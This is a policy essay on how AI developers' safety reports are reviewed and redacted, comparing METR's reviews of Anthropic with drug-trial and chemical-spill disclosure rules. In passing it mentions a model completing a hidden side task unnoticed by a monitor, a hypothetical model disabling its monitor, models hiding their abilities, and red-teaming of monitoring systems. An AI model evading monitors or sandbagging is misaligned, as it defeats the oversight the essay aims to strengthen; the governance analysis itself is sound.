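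METR worked under different terms each time. The table also includes METR (2026), a short pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a light review of another part of the August report.

| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
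| Sabotage, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers, one interview; about ten weeks | Checked it under a nondisclosure agreement; made no changes |
| Sabotage, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions; about four weeks | Could veto publication; METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days with the model | Could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
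| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact nonpublic information; METR could disclose that it had done so |

Anthropic did not veto any of these reviews, but a review that a company blocked would not appear in a list of published ones. METR wrote in March that it wanted to limit future checks to redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review under the older terms and also expected future terms to be different.

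### What more access costs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into use of the model, information about it, and time. A reviewer with "black-box" access can only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its refusals and filters turned off. "Grey-box" access also lets the reviewer, for example, train the model on new examples and see the probability the model gave each possible next word. "White-box" access gives the reviewer access to all of the model's internal calculations.

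The security risk rises with each level of access. A reviewer can use the model's word probabilities to work out its size and parts of its design. With white-box access, a dishonest reviewer might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Developers can reduce this risk by running the model on their own servers and giving reviewers a controlled connection to it.

Charnock and colleagues also compare levels of information. The table shows the lowest and highest.

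| Subject | Minimal information | Comprehensive information | What a leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; hazardous topics left in | Exact proportions, methods of selection and filtering, supervised searches | Methods that rivals could copy |
| Setup of the released product | Standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Full design of the software around the model | Product design and weak points |
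| Company's own tests | Brief assurances about the results | Full reports and transcripts | Hazardous biology and ways past safeguards |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident | Filter thresholds, safety training data, staff access rules | How to evade the safeguards |

Providing minimal information puts little burden on the developer, but the reviewer has to take much of it on trust. A yes-or-no assurance that a survey found no cause for concern would not have revealed the missing answer that Anthropic miscounted. Charnock and colleagues' lowest overall level therefore goes beyond minimal information about safeguards to include how the filters work and how well they perform. Under the EU's code of practice, evaluators are expected to assess whether safeguards work, which they can't do from a list of them.

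A reviewer judging a redaction usually needs comprehensive information more than white-box access. To judge Wexcombe's car-repair method, for example, the reviewer needs to see all the comparisons with the older method. She may also want to try the method herself, which requires permission to train the model. She doesn't need to inspect the model's internal calculations, though a reviewer who suspects that the model is deliberately hiding its abilities has a better reason to ask for access to them.

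Charnock and colleagues think developers could safely offer grey-box access now, using temporary accounts, access logs and reading rooms to limit leaks. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a model with private weights.

Reviewers are also a target for thieves, and a reviewer who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers should have to meet security standards as strict as the regulator's.

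### Too little time, money from the wrong place, and too few people

Under the EU's code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had only about a week. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the European figure. Evaluators with so little time can use existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun those that fail. By contrast, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system in 2026 and found new vulnerabilities.

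Developers object that a month-long review can delay a release, and that the model may change so much in that time that the results no longer apply. Reviewers can start earlier by reading test plans and data records while the company is still training the model, then use the 20 days to test a nearly finished version. If the company changes the model after that, they can repeat the most important tests.

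Reviewers' dependence on developers is harder to fix. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies. It also depends on them for access, since a developer that dislikes a review can decline to arrange another. Illinois would disqualify an auditor that owned shares in the developer. It is less clear whether free computing for an auditor's unrelated research would count as a financial interest.

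A regulator could remove much of the pressure by choosing the reviewer itself and collecting the fee from the developer. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so the legislature could add the cost of audits to that charge. The regulator would then need enough expertise to choose well. It could start with a list of approved reviewers and assign them at random, excluding anyone with a conflict of interest.

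The list of reviewers may be short. Suppose the eight developers in the earlier staffing example each release four models a year, and each release needs two reviewers in each of four fields, such as biology and cybersecurity, with each reviewer working for 20 business days. The reviews would take 5,120 working days a year, the work of about 23 full-time people. METR could not fill all of these jobs, because its 27 listed technical staff also do research and its reviews of Anthropic concentrated on sabotage and automated research. If five developers released models in the same month, they would need 40 reviewers at once.

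Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of qualified reviewers, because many people with the right skills have recently worked for a developer. A regulator could let them review companies they have never worked for, as long as they disclose their work history. It could also save the longest reviews for models much more capable than earlier ones, and use small teams for minor updates.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

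Reviewers also need to talk to the people who ran the tests, and those people need to know what they may say. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." According to the Associated Press's October 2026 story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

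The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These public statements don't show who is right. An employee with permission to talk to an evaluator may still send a document the company hasn't approved. A company may also enforce a vague rule only against people who have annoyed it. In either case, other employees will probably tell evaluators less if they can't work out what they're allowed to share.

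Clear rules for employee interviews would protect both sides. In METR's 2025 review, Anthropic asked for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews. A written agreement could provide for the same access and list the few subjects that need approval first, such as the details of an unreleased product. Whistleblower protection doesn't fully cover employees who speak to reviewers, since Illinois's version protects certain employees who report to officials or managers but doesn't mention auditors.

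### Terms for a reviewer's contract

The Illinois Act lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on auditors without an exception for warnings. An auditor who discovered that Wexcombe's safeguards had failed might therefore have to choose between breaching a contract and staying silent. The following terms would avoid that, and a legislature should make them mandatory so that a reviewer doesn't have to bargain for them:

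1. The regulator approves the reviewer, collects the fee from the developer and pays it on a fixed schedule. The developer may not end the contract early without the regulator's consent.
2. The reviewer discloses all payments, free computing and investments that connect its staff to any frontier developer, and any job offers they are considering from one.
3. The developer provides the complete record, including failed tests and relevant material that it left out of its report. If it refuses a request, the reviewer may publish the general subject of the request and the fact that the developer refused.
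4. The reviewer gets at least 20 business days with the model, and more if the developer changes it substantially.
5. The reviewer may take notes. The developer may require the reviewer to store them on its premises, but may not read, alter or destroy them.
6. Employees may answer the reviewer's questions privately through an agreed channel. The developer may not punish anyone for an honest answer given there, and must list in advance any subjects that need approval.
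7. The developer has ten working days to check the draft for secrets. It may remove only the words that would reveal one, and may not veto the review or change its conclusions.
8. The reviewer may state publicly that a redaction misleads readers, that a conclusion depends on hidden evidence, or that there was too little access to reach a conclusion.
9. The reviewer may send the regulator any part of the record that it reasonably believes shows a serious danger or a violation of the law, without warning the developer first. No confidentiality term applies to such a report, and the developer may not sue, withhold payment or cut off access because of it.
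10. The reviewer protects the record to the regulator's security standards, reports any breach within 72 hours, and pays for losses caused by a deliberate leak.

Developers will worry most about the eighth term, because saying that a redaction is misleading can itself reveal information. If Wexcombe publishes a score of 12 percent, hides the test conditions, and the reviewer calls this misleading, rivals will guess that the model can do much better. But the DNA suppliers need to know this, and it doesn't tell rivals how to copy Wexcombe's technique. The reviewer could first give Wexcombe five working days to correct the summary, unless the danger is urgent. If Wexcombe refuses, the reviewer could publish a standard sentence: "The redaction on page 9 would lead a reasonable reader to underestimate this risk."

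The ninth term needs statutory support because a contract between Wexcombe and its reviewer can't bind other companies. The record may contain a supplier's secrets, and the supplier could sue the reviewer over a warning that Wexcombe had agreed to allow. The law should protect the reviewer from those claims too, as long as the warning goes only to the regulator.

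## Publishing redacted safety reports

A reviewer can warn that a redaction misleads readers, but most people will still see only the published document. Drug regulators have long experience turning confidential reports into public ones. A drug company writes up each trial in a clinical study report, which can run to thousands of pages and covers the trial's plan, statistics and side effects. For decades, doctors usually saw only a journal article of about ten pages.

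### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents with major depression in a trial called Study 329. Of these adolescents, 93 took paroxetine, 95 an older drug and 87 a placebo. A 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

The article listed academic authors, but *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a medical communications company ghostwrote it from a summary of the final study report. SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud over how it had reported its trials, and GSK agreed in the settlement to post trial results online.

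In 2015 independent researchers published a reanalysis of the company's records. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also read the case report forms, the original records on each patient, for 34 percent of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* explains that they moved some events into more serious categories, such as from "mood lability" to "suicidality." They counted 11 adolescents on paroxetine with suicidal or self-harming behavior. The 2001 article had reported five, under the heading of emotional lability.

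Readers got the wrong impression from that article because the company chose the categories and what to put in the summary. The article had no redactions, so a rule that covered only redactions would not have helped. The same could happen in AI if a developer recorded a model's attempt to switch off its monitor as "unexpected tool use." A regulator should therefore define the categories itself and let reviewers read a sample of the original records.

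Bad summaries also last a long time. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) still had to examine how older trials with data problems affected their estimates in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*.

### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled Roche's influenza drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) partly because they expected it to keep people out of the hospital. A 2003 analysis had reported 59 percent fewer hospital admissions among treated patients. It pooled ten company-sponsored trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, relied on that analysis in 2006. When its reviewers later tried to check the figures, Roche declined to provide the data, then sent a selection of files.

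The reviewers eventually obtained about 3,200 pages from Roche and tens of thousands more from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union. This was still only part of what Roche held. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, they explain that they could not have learned from journals how many relevant trials existed, or that serious adverse events had occurred in trials whose published papers didn't report them.

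*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) is a review based on the full study reports from 20 Tamiflu trials. The drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and made nausea and vomiting more common. The reviewers found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions.

*Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* objects that the Cochrane team analyzed everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have influenza. Another analysis, which Roche funded, found a benefit only among patients with a confirmed infection. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* also used clinical study reports. It acknowledges that it might have missed an effect because so few patients were hospitalized,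 but adds that any such effect would be so small that doctors would have to treat a very large number of people to prevent one admission.

Access to the reports let outsiders see that the original claim about Tamiflu rested on mostly unpublished trials, a fact they should have known before governments began stockpiling the drug. It did not settle whether governments should stockpile it.

### How Europe publishes trial reports

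EMA's Policy 0070 took effect in 2015, and the agency published the first reports under it in October 2016. EMA now does this routinely, without waiting for someone to request a report. The process has five main steps:

1. The company sends EMA its clinical reports with the proposed redactions marked, and gives a reason for each commercial one.
2. EMA accepts or refuses each redaction. It refuses to let companies remove whole paragraphs or pages, or anything already in the public domain, according to Mondaq.
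3. EMA sends the company its conclusion on the full set of reports. The company has seven days to agree in writing, LexBlog explains, and then submits a final redacted version.
4. EMA publishes the reports. Its deadline is 120 days after its scientific committee gives an opinion on the drug.
5. Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen, and researchers who identify themselves can download them. The terms forbid commercial use, including using the reports to get another company's drug approved.

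Readers can see from the labels on the redactions why text is missing. EMA's *Clinical data publication* describes a light blue box marked "PPD" for protected personal data, and commercial redactions have a separate label. EMA also publishes the company's explanation of how it anonymized patient data and how much this reduced the data's usefulness. An AI developer should have to make a similar statement about its redactions, because the developer knows which conclusions a reader can no longer check.

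The European Medicines Agency (EMA) holds that "the overwhelming majority of data in clinical reports is not commercially confidential," as quoted in BioPharm International's *EMA Responds to Questions about Confidential Information*. A company that wants to redact a passage has to explain how releasing it would damage the company's economic interests.

In the first year of publication, EMA released about 1.3 million pages on 50 drugs. Only about 130 of those pages (0.01 percent) had commercial redactions. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that EMA refused most of the commercial redactions companies proposed.

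The low figure also reflects how companies organize their applications. They describe the manufacturing process, which is often the most valuable secret, in a separate part that EMA doesn't publish. AI developers could do the same by putting training techniques in a confidential annex and test results in the main report. The regulator would then have less to argue about, as long as it could read the annex and check that it contained no test results.

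However, strict review can encourage companies to leave confidential information out of the study report altogether. A senior official at the drug company Janssen advised other companies that this was the safest way to protect it. Certara, a company that helps drug makers prepare these documents, likewise says that clinical documents should not contain such information. Omitting a supplier's price is harmless, but if a company omits something a regulator needs to judge the trial, neither the regulator nor the public will see it. The rule must therefore specify what the full report has to contain before it limits redactions.

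Publication also takes staff. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) suspended most publication in December 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made exceptions for COVID-19 drugs and vaccines but did not resume wider publication until September 2023. A state AI office could avoid a similar gap by requiring developers to publish the documents themselves on time and correct any improper redactions later.

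The ban on commercial use would be as hard to enforce in AI as the pesticide law's payments for data, because a rival could use a published testing method privately.

### The PTC and MSD rulings

People can also ask EMA for documents under the EU's general law on public access. One request was for a clinical study report on Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' drug for a muscle-wasting disease, and others were for toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine from MSD Animal Health. EMA decided to release the reports with some redactions, and both companies sued.

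The companies argued that the law should presume the entire reports to be confidential. According to the CJEU, the EU's highest court, EMA argued that nothing in the reports was confidential apart from what it had already redacted. The court ruled for EMA in January 2020. It held that the agency did not have to apply a general presumption of confidentiality, the law firm Van Bael & Bellis explains. A company that objects to disclosure has to identify the passages and show how releasing them would cause specific, reasonably foreseeable harm.

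The court reached this outcome even though its own adviser, Advocate General Hogan, had recommended the opposite, according to Bore (2020) in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*. The companies had reason to worry about who would read the reports, because another drug company wanted PTC's report, according to cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*.

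The court decided that EMA didn't have to presume these documents were confidential, but it did not forbid agencies to presume that some kinds of document are. The same access law covers the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, so the safety reports that AI developers send to the Office could lead to a similar case. A developer would have a better argument than PTC did, because the AI Act contains its own confidentiality duty and the reports describe safeguards that attackers would like to defeat. A legislature that wants these reports to be public should settle the question in legislation rather than leave it to judges.

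### Canada and the United States

Under regulations Canada adopted in 2019, most of the clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada makes a final decision on the drug. The company can still protect information it did not use to support the drug's proposed use, and descriptions of tests, methods or assays that only it uses. Health Canada also publishes reports on drugs it has refused, which matters because a refused drug may resemble one that another company is still testing.

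The exception for a company's own tests would cover Wexcombe's car-repair method. The test results would still be public, since the exception protects only the description of the test. Canada's rule therefore comes close to the fixed list of facts proposed earlier, with the advantage that a company knows before it applies what will become public.

Companies can prepare a single package for both agencies, an option covered in EMA's questions and answers on the policy. California, New York and Illinois have almost identical redaction clauses, so they could also agree on one format. A developer would then redact each document once, and readers wouldn't have to compare three versions to see what each state had let it remove.

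In July 2025, the US FDA published more than 200 "complete response letters," in which it tells a company why it won't approve a drug in its current form. The first batch concerned drugs that FDA later approved. In September 2025, it added 89 letters, including some about drugs that remained unapproved, and said it would publish new letters promptly. Before publishing a letter, FDA removes trade secrets and other confidential commercial information.

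Companies had been free to describe these letters as they liked. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 14 percent of the agency's statements. For 11 of the letters, the company issued no press release. Investors and patients who relied on the companies' accounts would have missed most of FDA's objections.

A trial report contains the company's evidence, and a refusal letter explains what the regulator thought of it. AI regulators could publish both. For example, a state office that told Wexcombe to correct a misleading report could remove any attack details from its letter and publish the rest. Customers then wouldn't have to rely on Wexcombe's description of the problem, and publishing would take little extra work because the office has to write the letter anyway.

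### Whether publication has done harm

Companies have predicted serious losses from these policies, but there is little evidence that such losses have occurred. PTC and MSD had a strong incentive to show the court specific harm, but did not persuade it. Drug companies have kept applying for approval in Europe and Canada, though they could hardly afford to leave either market. Other rules also limit the damage. In the EU, for example, a maker of generic drugs can't rely on another company's trials for eight years after approval, even if the trials are public.

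Publication may also harm a company in ways it can't prove, since it might never find out that a rival read its report and then designed a better trial. The cost of preparing documents is easier to see, because someone has to search thousands of pages for details that could identify a patient.

For research, the main risk is that companies will stop writing some information down. The advice to leave secrets out of study reports suggests that some drug companies have done this, though it doesn't show how often or whether they left out anything important. AI developers have more freedom to do the same, because drug companies must follow an international template for study reports and AI has no such template.

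The evidence from drugs supports publishing AI test results and conditions. It gives much less support for publishing testing techniques, because AI has no equivalent of the eight years of protection that drugs receive.

### Redactions in three AI reports

Anthropic publishes long risk reports and marks at least some of what it removes, so its reports are the best place to see how redaction works in AI. It wrote them under its own policy, and where legal requirements differ from that policy, it addresses them in separate documents. The reports therefore show what a relatively open developer does when it can decide the details itself.

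Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 runs to 53 pages and contains the five marked redactions that METR reviewed. The introduction gives two general reasons for them. Anthropic removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit." It gave the same two reasons in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Each redaction in the Opus report has a footnote of a single sentence:

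| Subject of the surrounding text | Reason in the footnote |
|---|---|
| Whether the model is reliable enough to hide its goals in many tests | Intellectual property protection |
| Automatic filters on training data | Intellectual property protection |
| Use of Claude by other AI developers | Intellectual property protection |
| How much the model differs from its predecessor, Opus 4.5 | Intellectual property protection |
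| Rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights | Public safety considerations |

A reader can guess the subject of each redaction from its position, but the footnotes don't show whether the missing text is a number or several paragraphs, or whether the claim beside it depends on what is missing. "Intellectual property" is also a poor label, because it includes patents and copyrighted books, which are public, while the state laws refer to trade secrets. METR thought the public safety footnote should have mentioned operational security too.

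The redaction about Opus 4.5 shows why readers need more than a footnote. Anthropic argued that the two models were similar enough that its good experience with the older one was reassuring about the newer one. METR, which had private information about the changes in scale and training, thought they might be too large for that experience to be strongly reassuring. It considered this a minor issue and still agreed that the overall risk was very low. But someone who saw only the footnote would not know that the missing details were relevant to the argument.

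Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains a larger gap. Its table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]," without a title. The appendix's position between those on protection levels and the security of model weights suggests its subject but doesn't establish it. Its length is also unclear because the next appendix starts on the same page. A title such as "Details of security monitoring" would probably have helped attackers very little.

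In the report that followed in August, Anthropic redacted an entire incident. The company had asked an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 to check the draft for omissions and excessive redactions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model described the incident as among the most informative about alignment, meaning whether the models act as their developer intends. In its 24-minute review, the model wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident secret.

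A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, and Anthropic may have had a good reason that it couldn't explain publicly. Still, readers of the August report know the incident happened and can ask about it.

Telling readers what kinds of information were redacted can take very little text. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, staff member Sato listed the redactions in a forum comment: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none had affected METR's conclusions. The list is about 30 words long and reveals nothing valuable, but it should have been in the evaluation itself.

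### Gaps that leave no mark

When a passage is visibly blacked out, readers know that something is missing and can ask a regulator to look at it, but an unmarked omission gives them no warning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found the August report moderately reassuring on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it," which readers can't confirm from a published document.

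In its report on Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic wrote that in one test the model completed a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing 18 percent of the time. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true rate was probably lower, but the published discussion of the test doesn't mention these problems. Learning about them made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. Other readers couldn't make either adjustment, and no redaction rule would have covered the omission.

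A company can also leave a risk out of its report because it doesn't know the risk exists. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. After discovering the gap, it reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low."

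Reviewers can catch some deliberate omissions, as METR has. A fixed set of headings can catch some deliberate and accidental omissions by making the company consider each topic. If the February report had needed a section called "Places where the safeguards do not run," someone at Anthropic would have had to list them and might have noticed the contractor platforms.

### A format for redacted reports

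The state laws don't specify how much detail a developer must give about each redaction. A regulator could settle this with a standard format, starting with the headings. The risk section of every transparency report could have these eight:

1. Model version, and who ran the tests
2. Every risk test begun, including those that the company abandoned
3. Highest and average scores
4. Test conditions, including attempts, tools, extra training and refusals
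5. Safeguards, and places where they do not run
6. Known failures and incidents
7. Conclusions, and evidence against them
8. List of redactions

A developer with nothing to report under a heading would have to write "none," which would make deliberate omissions riskier. A company that leaves out an abandoned test can now say that nobody asked about it. If it had to write "none" and did so while knowing of such a test, it would be making a false statement, which all three state laws prohibit if the statement is material. The list of tests would also give readers the total number of studies, which the Cochrane reviewers lacked.

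Each redaction should have a code for its legal ground, and a developer that has two grounds should list both. The code would also determine when the redaction expires:

| Code | Ground | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| TS | Trade secret | One year, unless the developer justifies it again |
| CY | Cybersecurity | When the developer fixes the weakness, or after 90 days unless it explains the delay |
| PS | Public safety | Yearly review by a specialist; no automatic release |
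| NS | National security | Yearly review by the responsible agency; no automatic release |
| LW | Required by another law, which the developer must name | When that law allows release |

When a redaction protecting trade secrets or cybersecurity expired, the developer would publish the redacted text, using the unredacted copy it already has to keep. Redactions protecting public safety need a review instead of automatic release because some information stays dangerous. Otherwise, if an employee forgot to renew a claim, the developer could end up publishing a step in making a pathogen.

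The developer should also use neutral terms to describe what it removed, such as "a filter setting" or "the name of a supplier." "Sensitive details" is too vague, and "information that does not affect our conclusions" is an argument rather than a description. The list of redactions should have a separate column for whether a conclusion depends on the missing text, so that a reviewer can check the answer.

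The list should give the length of each redaction in broad bands, such as "under ten words" or "one to three paragraphs." Exact lengths can help someone guess a short phrase, especially with a language model. Readers can still use broad bands to tell a missing number from a missing chapter. Like EMA, the regulator should also refuse to let developers remove a whole paragraph when removing a few words would be enough.

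### One passage, redacted badly and well

Here is a passage from the full version of an invented Wexcombe report, dated June 1, 2027:

> We tested model W-17 on 300 questions about making a pathogen. It scored 12 percent with refusals on and one attempt per question. It scored 83 percent with refusals off, access to search tools and ten attempts per question. Before the second test, we trained it further on 3,000 car-repair manuals. On one of six earlier models, this method gave a score 20 points lower than our older method did. The filter on the released product blocks any request it rates above 0.7. In March it missed 9 percent of harmful requests, mostly ones that users had split across several messages.

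A careless or evasive company might publish this:

> We tested our model on questions about making a pathogen. It scored 12 percent. [Remaining text redacted: proprietary and sensitive.]

The marked redaction is far too broad, and its label doesn't correspond to any legal ground. The unmarked changes are worse because Wexcombe has deleted the model's name and the conditions of the first test, so a DNA supplier would think that 12 percent was the best the model could do.

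A better version removes only eight words:

> We tested model W-17 on 300 questions about making a pathogen. It scored 12 percent with refusals on and one attempt per question. It scored 83 percent with refusals off, access to search tools and ten attempts per question. Before the second test, we trained it further on [TS-1]. On one of six earlier models, this method gave a score 20 points lower than our older method did. The filter on the released product blocks any request it rates above [CY-1]. In March it missed 9 percent of harmful requests, mostly ones that users had [CY-2].

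The list at the end of the report would explain the three gaps:

| Mark | What is missing | Length | Does a conclusion depend on it? | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-1 | Type of material used for extra training | Under ten words | Partly; the comparison with the older method lets readers judge the results | June 1, 2028 |
| CY-1 | A filter setting | One number | No; the filter's miss rate is public | August 30, 2027, or when the setting changes |
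| CY-2 | How users arranged the requests that the filter missed | Under ten words | Partly; it affects how easily others could repeat the attack | August 30, 2027, or when Wexcombe fixes the filter |

The DNA supplier can now see the 83 percent score and how Wexcombe got it. A rival learns that extra training helps but not what kind, and an attacker learns that the filter has a weakness but not how to exploit it. Wexcombe might still object that the word "arranged" is too strong a hint. The regulator could let it write "a feature of the requests" until the fix is ready, but should not let it remove the 9 percent figure.

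## Releasing confidential details after an accident or incident

The redaction codes would let Wexcombe hide a weakness in its filter for up to 90 days while it works on a fix. That is far too slow for a doctor whose patient has swallowed an unnamed chemical, or for a company that finds someone else's AI agent on its servers. They may need only one or two hidden facts, but they need them within hours and can't wait for a regulator to rule on a trade secret claim. Wrongly withholding a secret can do far more harm in an emergency than at other times, while wrongly releasing one harms its owner about as much as it always would.

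Two industrial accidents in 2014 show how the delays arise. Trade secrets contributed in both cases, but a company also left out information and an agency reportedly didn't pass information on.

### The second chemical in the Elk River

On January 9, 2014, a Freedom Industries tank in Charleston, West Virginia, leaked about 10,000 gallons of a liquid used to clean coal. Some of it reached the Elk River, 1.5 miles upstream of the intake for a plant that supplied drinking water to about 300,000 people. The timeline comes mainly from *Chemical Spill Contaminates Public Water Supply in Charleston, West Virginia* (2016), a report by the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

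| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 9, 11:05 a.m. | State inspectors arrive and find the leak |
| 11:56 a.m. | The state tells the water company that the chemical, crude MCHM, may be a flocculant, which makes particles clump together |
| 1:42 p.m. | After reading the safety data sheet, a water company supervisor tells managers it is a frothing agent instead |
| 6:00 p.m. | The water company tells customers not to use the water |
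| January 13 to 18 | The water company lifts the ban, one area at a time |
| January 21 | Freedom discloses that the tank also held a second chemical, PPH |
| January 22 | Under a new state order, Freedom gives the full mixture: 88.5 percent crude MCHM, 7.3 percent PPH and 4.2 percent water |

The early mistake about the flocculant delayed the warning, because the water company assumed its filters could remove the chemical. Freedom had also put the leak at only 1,000 gallons.

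Some customers had been using the water again for eight days when officials learned about PPH. Simpson (2014) reports in *Company in West Virginia spill failed to disclose second chemical* that the state had ordered Freedom to disclose the tank's contents immediately after the spill. WVDEP's *Freedom verifies two chemicals (Crude MCHM, PPH) in tank* quotes Freedom as saying that it used PPH to stretch its limited supply of MCHM. That does not explain why Freedom took 12 days to disclose the PPH.

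Officials then found that PPH's safety data sheet described it only as "polyglycol ethers" and withheld its identity as "proprietary." Denison (2014), in *Yet another chemical identified as present in West Virginia chemical spill*, searched for the name in a large federal chemical database and found nothing more. A day later, Denison (2014), in *Another new wrinkle on the “new” mystery chemical in West Virginia spill*, relayed a newspaper report that Freedom had identified PPH as a mixture of two Dow Chemical products.

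The secrecy claim therefore delayed disclosure by about a day, and Freedom's omission delayed it by 12. The omission may have done no physical harm, since tests of 30 water samples taken since January 10 found no PPH above two parts per million, according to WGBH's *drinking water not tested for tens of thousands of chemicals* (2014). But the officials who lifted the ban couldn't have known that. An emergency rule should first require the company to list everything involved, including anything it considers minor or secret, because nobody can challenge a secrecy claim for a chemical they have never heard of.

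### Five days for a list in Ohio

At about 9 a.m. on June 28, 2014, a fire broke out at the oil company Statoil's fracking site near Clarington, Ohio, where Halliburton was working. More than 30 explosions followed. Firefighters sprayed at least 300,000 gallons of water, and the runoff carried chemicals into a creek that joins the Ohio River 1.7 miles upstream of a public water intake.

*Statoil Eisenbarth Well Response* (Justice, 2014) is the daily record kept by EPA's coordinator at the site. Officials soon had the names of the main products there and many of their ingredients. One product, GasPerm 1000, also contained "proprietary components," and about 7,000 gallons of it were lost in the fire.

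Justice's record allows a useful comparison with another product, BE-9. Its main ingredient also had no approved test, but officials knew the ingredient's name. By June 29, they had obtained an industry method with help from a federal health agency and given it to Statoil's consultant, who was to develop a laboratory test. For the secret part of GasPerm, officials could only plan to add any tests that proved necessary.

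Halliburton gave EPA and Ohio EPA the missing ingredients on July 3, five days after the fire. It had reportedly given the information to the state's natural resources department after two days, but NRDC's *Halliburton takes 5 days to provide chemical information at Ohio fracking explosion* explains that the department did not share it with either agency. The county's emergency director and firefighters also waited days for information about the chemicals, according to Canary Media's *Ohio firefighters kept in the dark on drilling and fracking chemicals*. The FracFocus registry could not provide this information because it records the chemicals companies inject into a well, not those stored beside it.

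Once the agencies had the list of ingredients, they concluded that their existing tests would be enough if the laboratory also reported substances it could identify only tentatively. Getting the list earlier probably wouldn't have saved the fish, since wildlife officials had already counted about 70,000 dead by June 30. But firefighters would have known what they were standing in, and the agencies wouldn't have spent several days guessing what to look for in the water.

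If a rule requires a company only to tell "the state", the company can comply by telling an office that isn't handling the emergency. The rule should name the people who must receive the information and require any agency that gets it first to pass it to them the same day.

### Disclosure first, paperwork later

Since the 1980s, federal rules have given doctors a good way to get secret chemical names in an emergency. The hazard communication standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lets a manufacturer leave a trade-secret chemical's name off a safety data sheet if the sheet still describes the hazards. But when a treating clinician decides that there is a medical emergency and that the name is needed for treatment, the manufacturer must disclose it immediately. It can ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement only afterward, "as soon as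 circumstances permit."

Outside emergencies, a health professional has to apply in writing, explain why less information wouldn't be enough, and agree to confidentiality before the company discloses the details. The company has 30 days to refuse in writing, and the health professional can refer a refusal to OSHA.

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 gives doctors and nurses a similar emergency right when a chemical from an industrial site may have harmed someone. It also lets health professionals who work for local governments obtain secret chemical names for preventive work, but they must first make a written request and sign an agreement.

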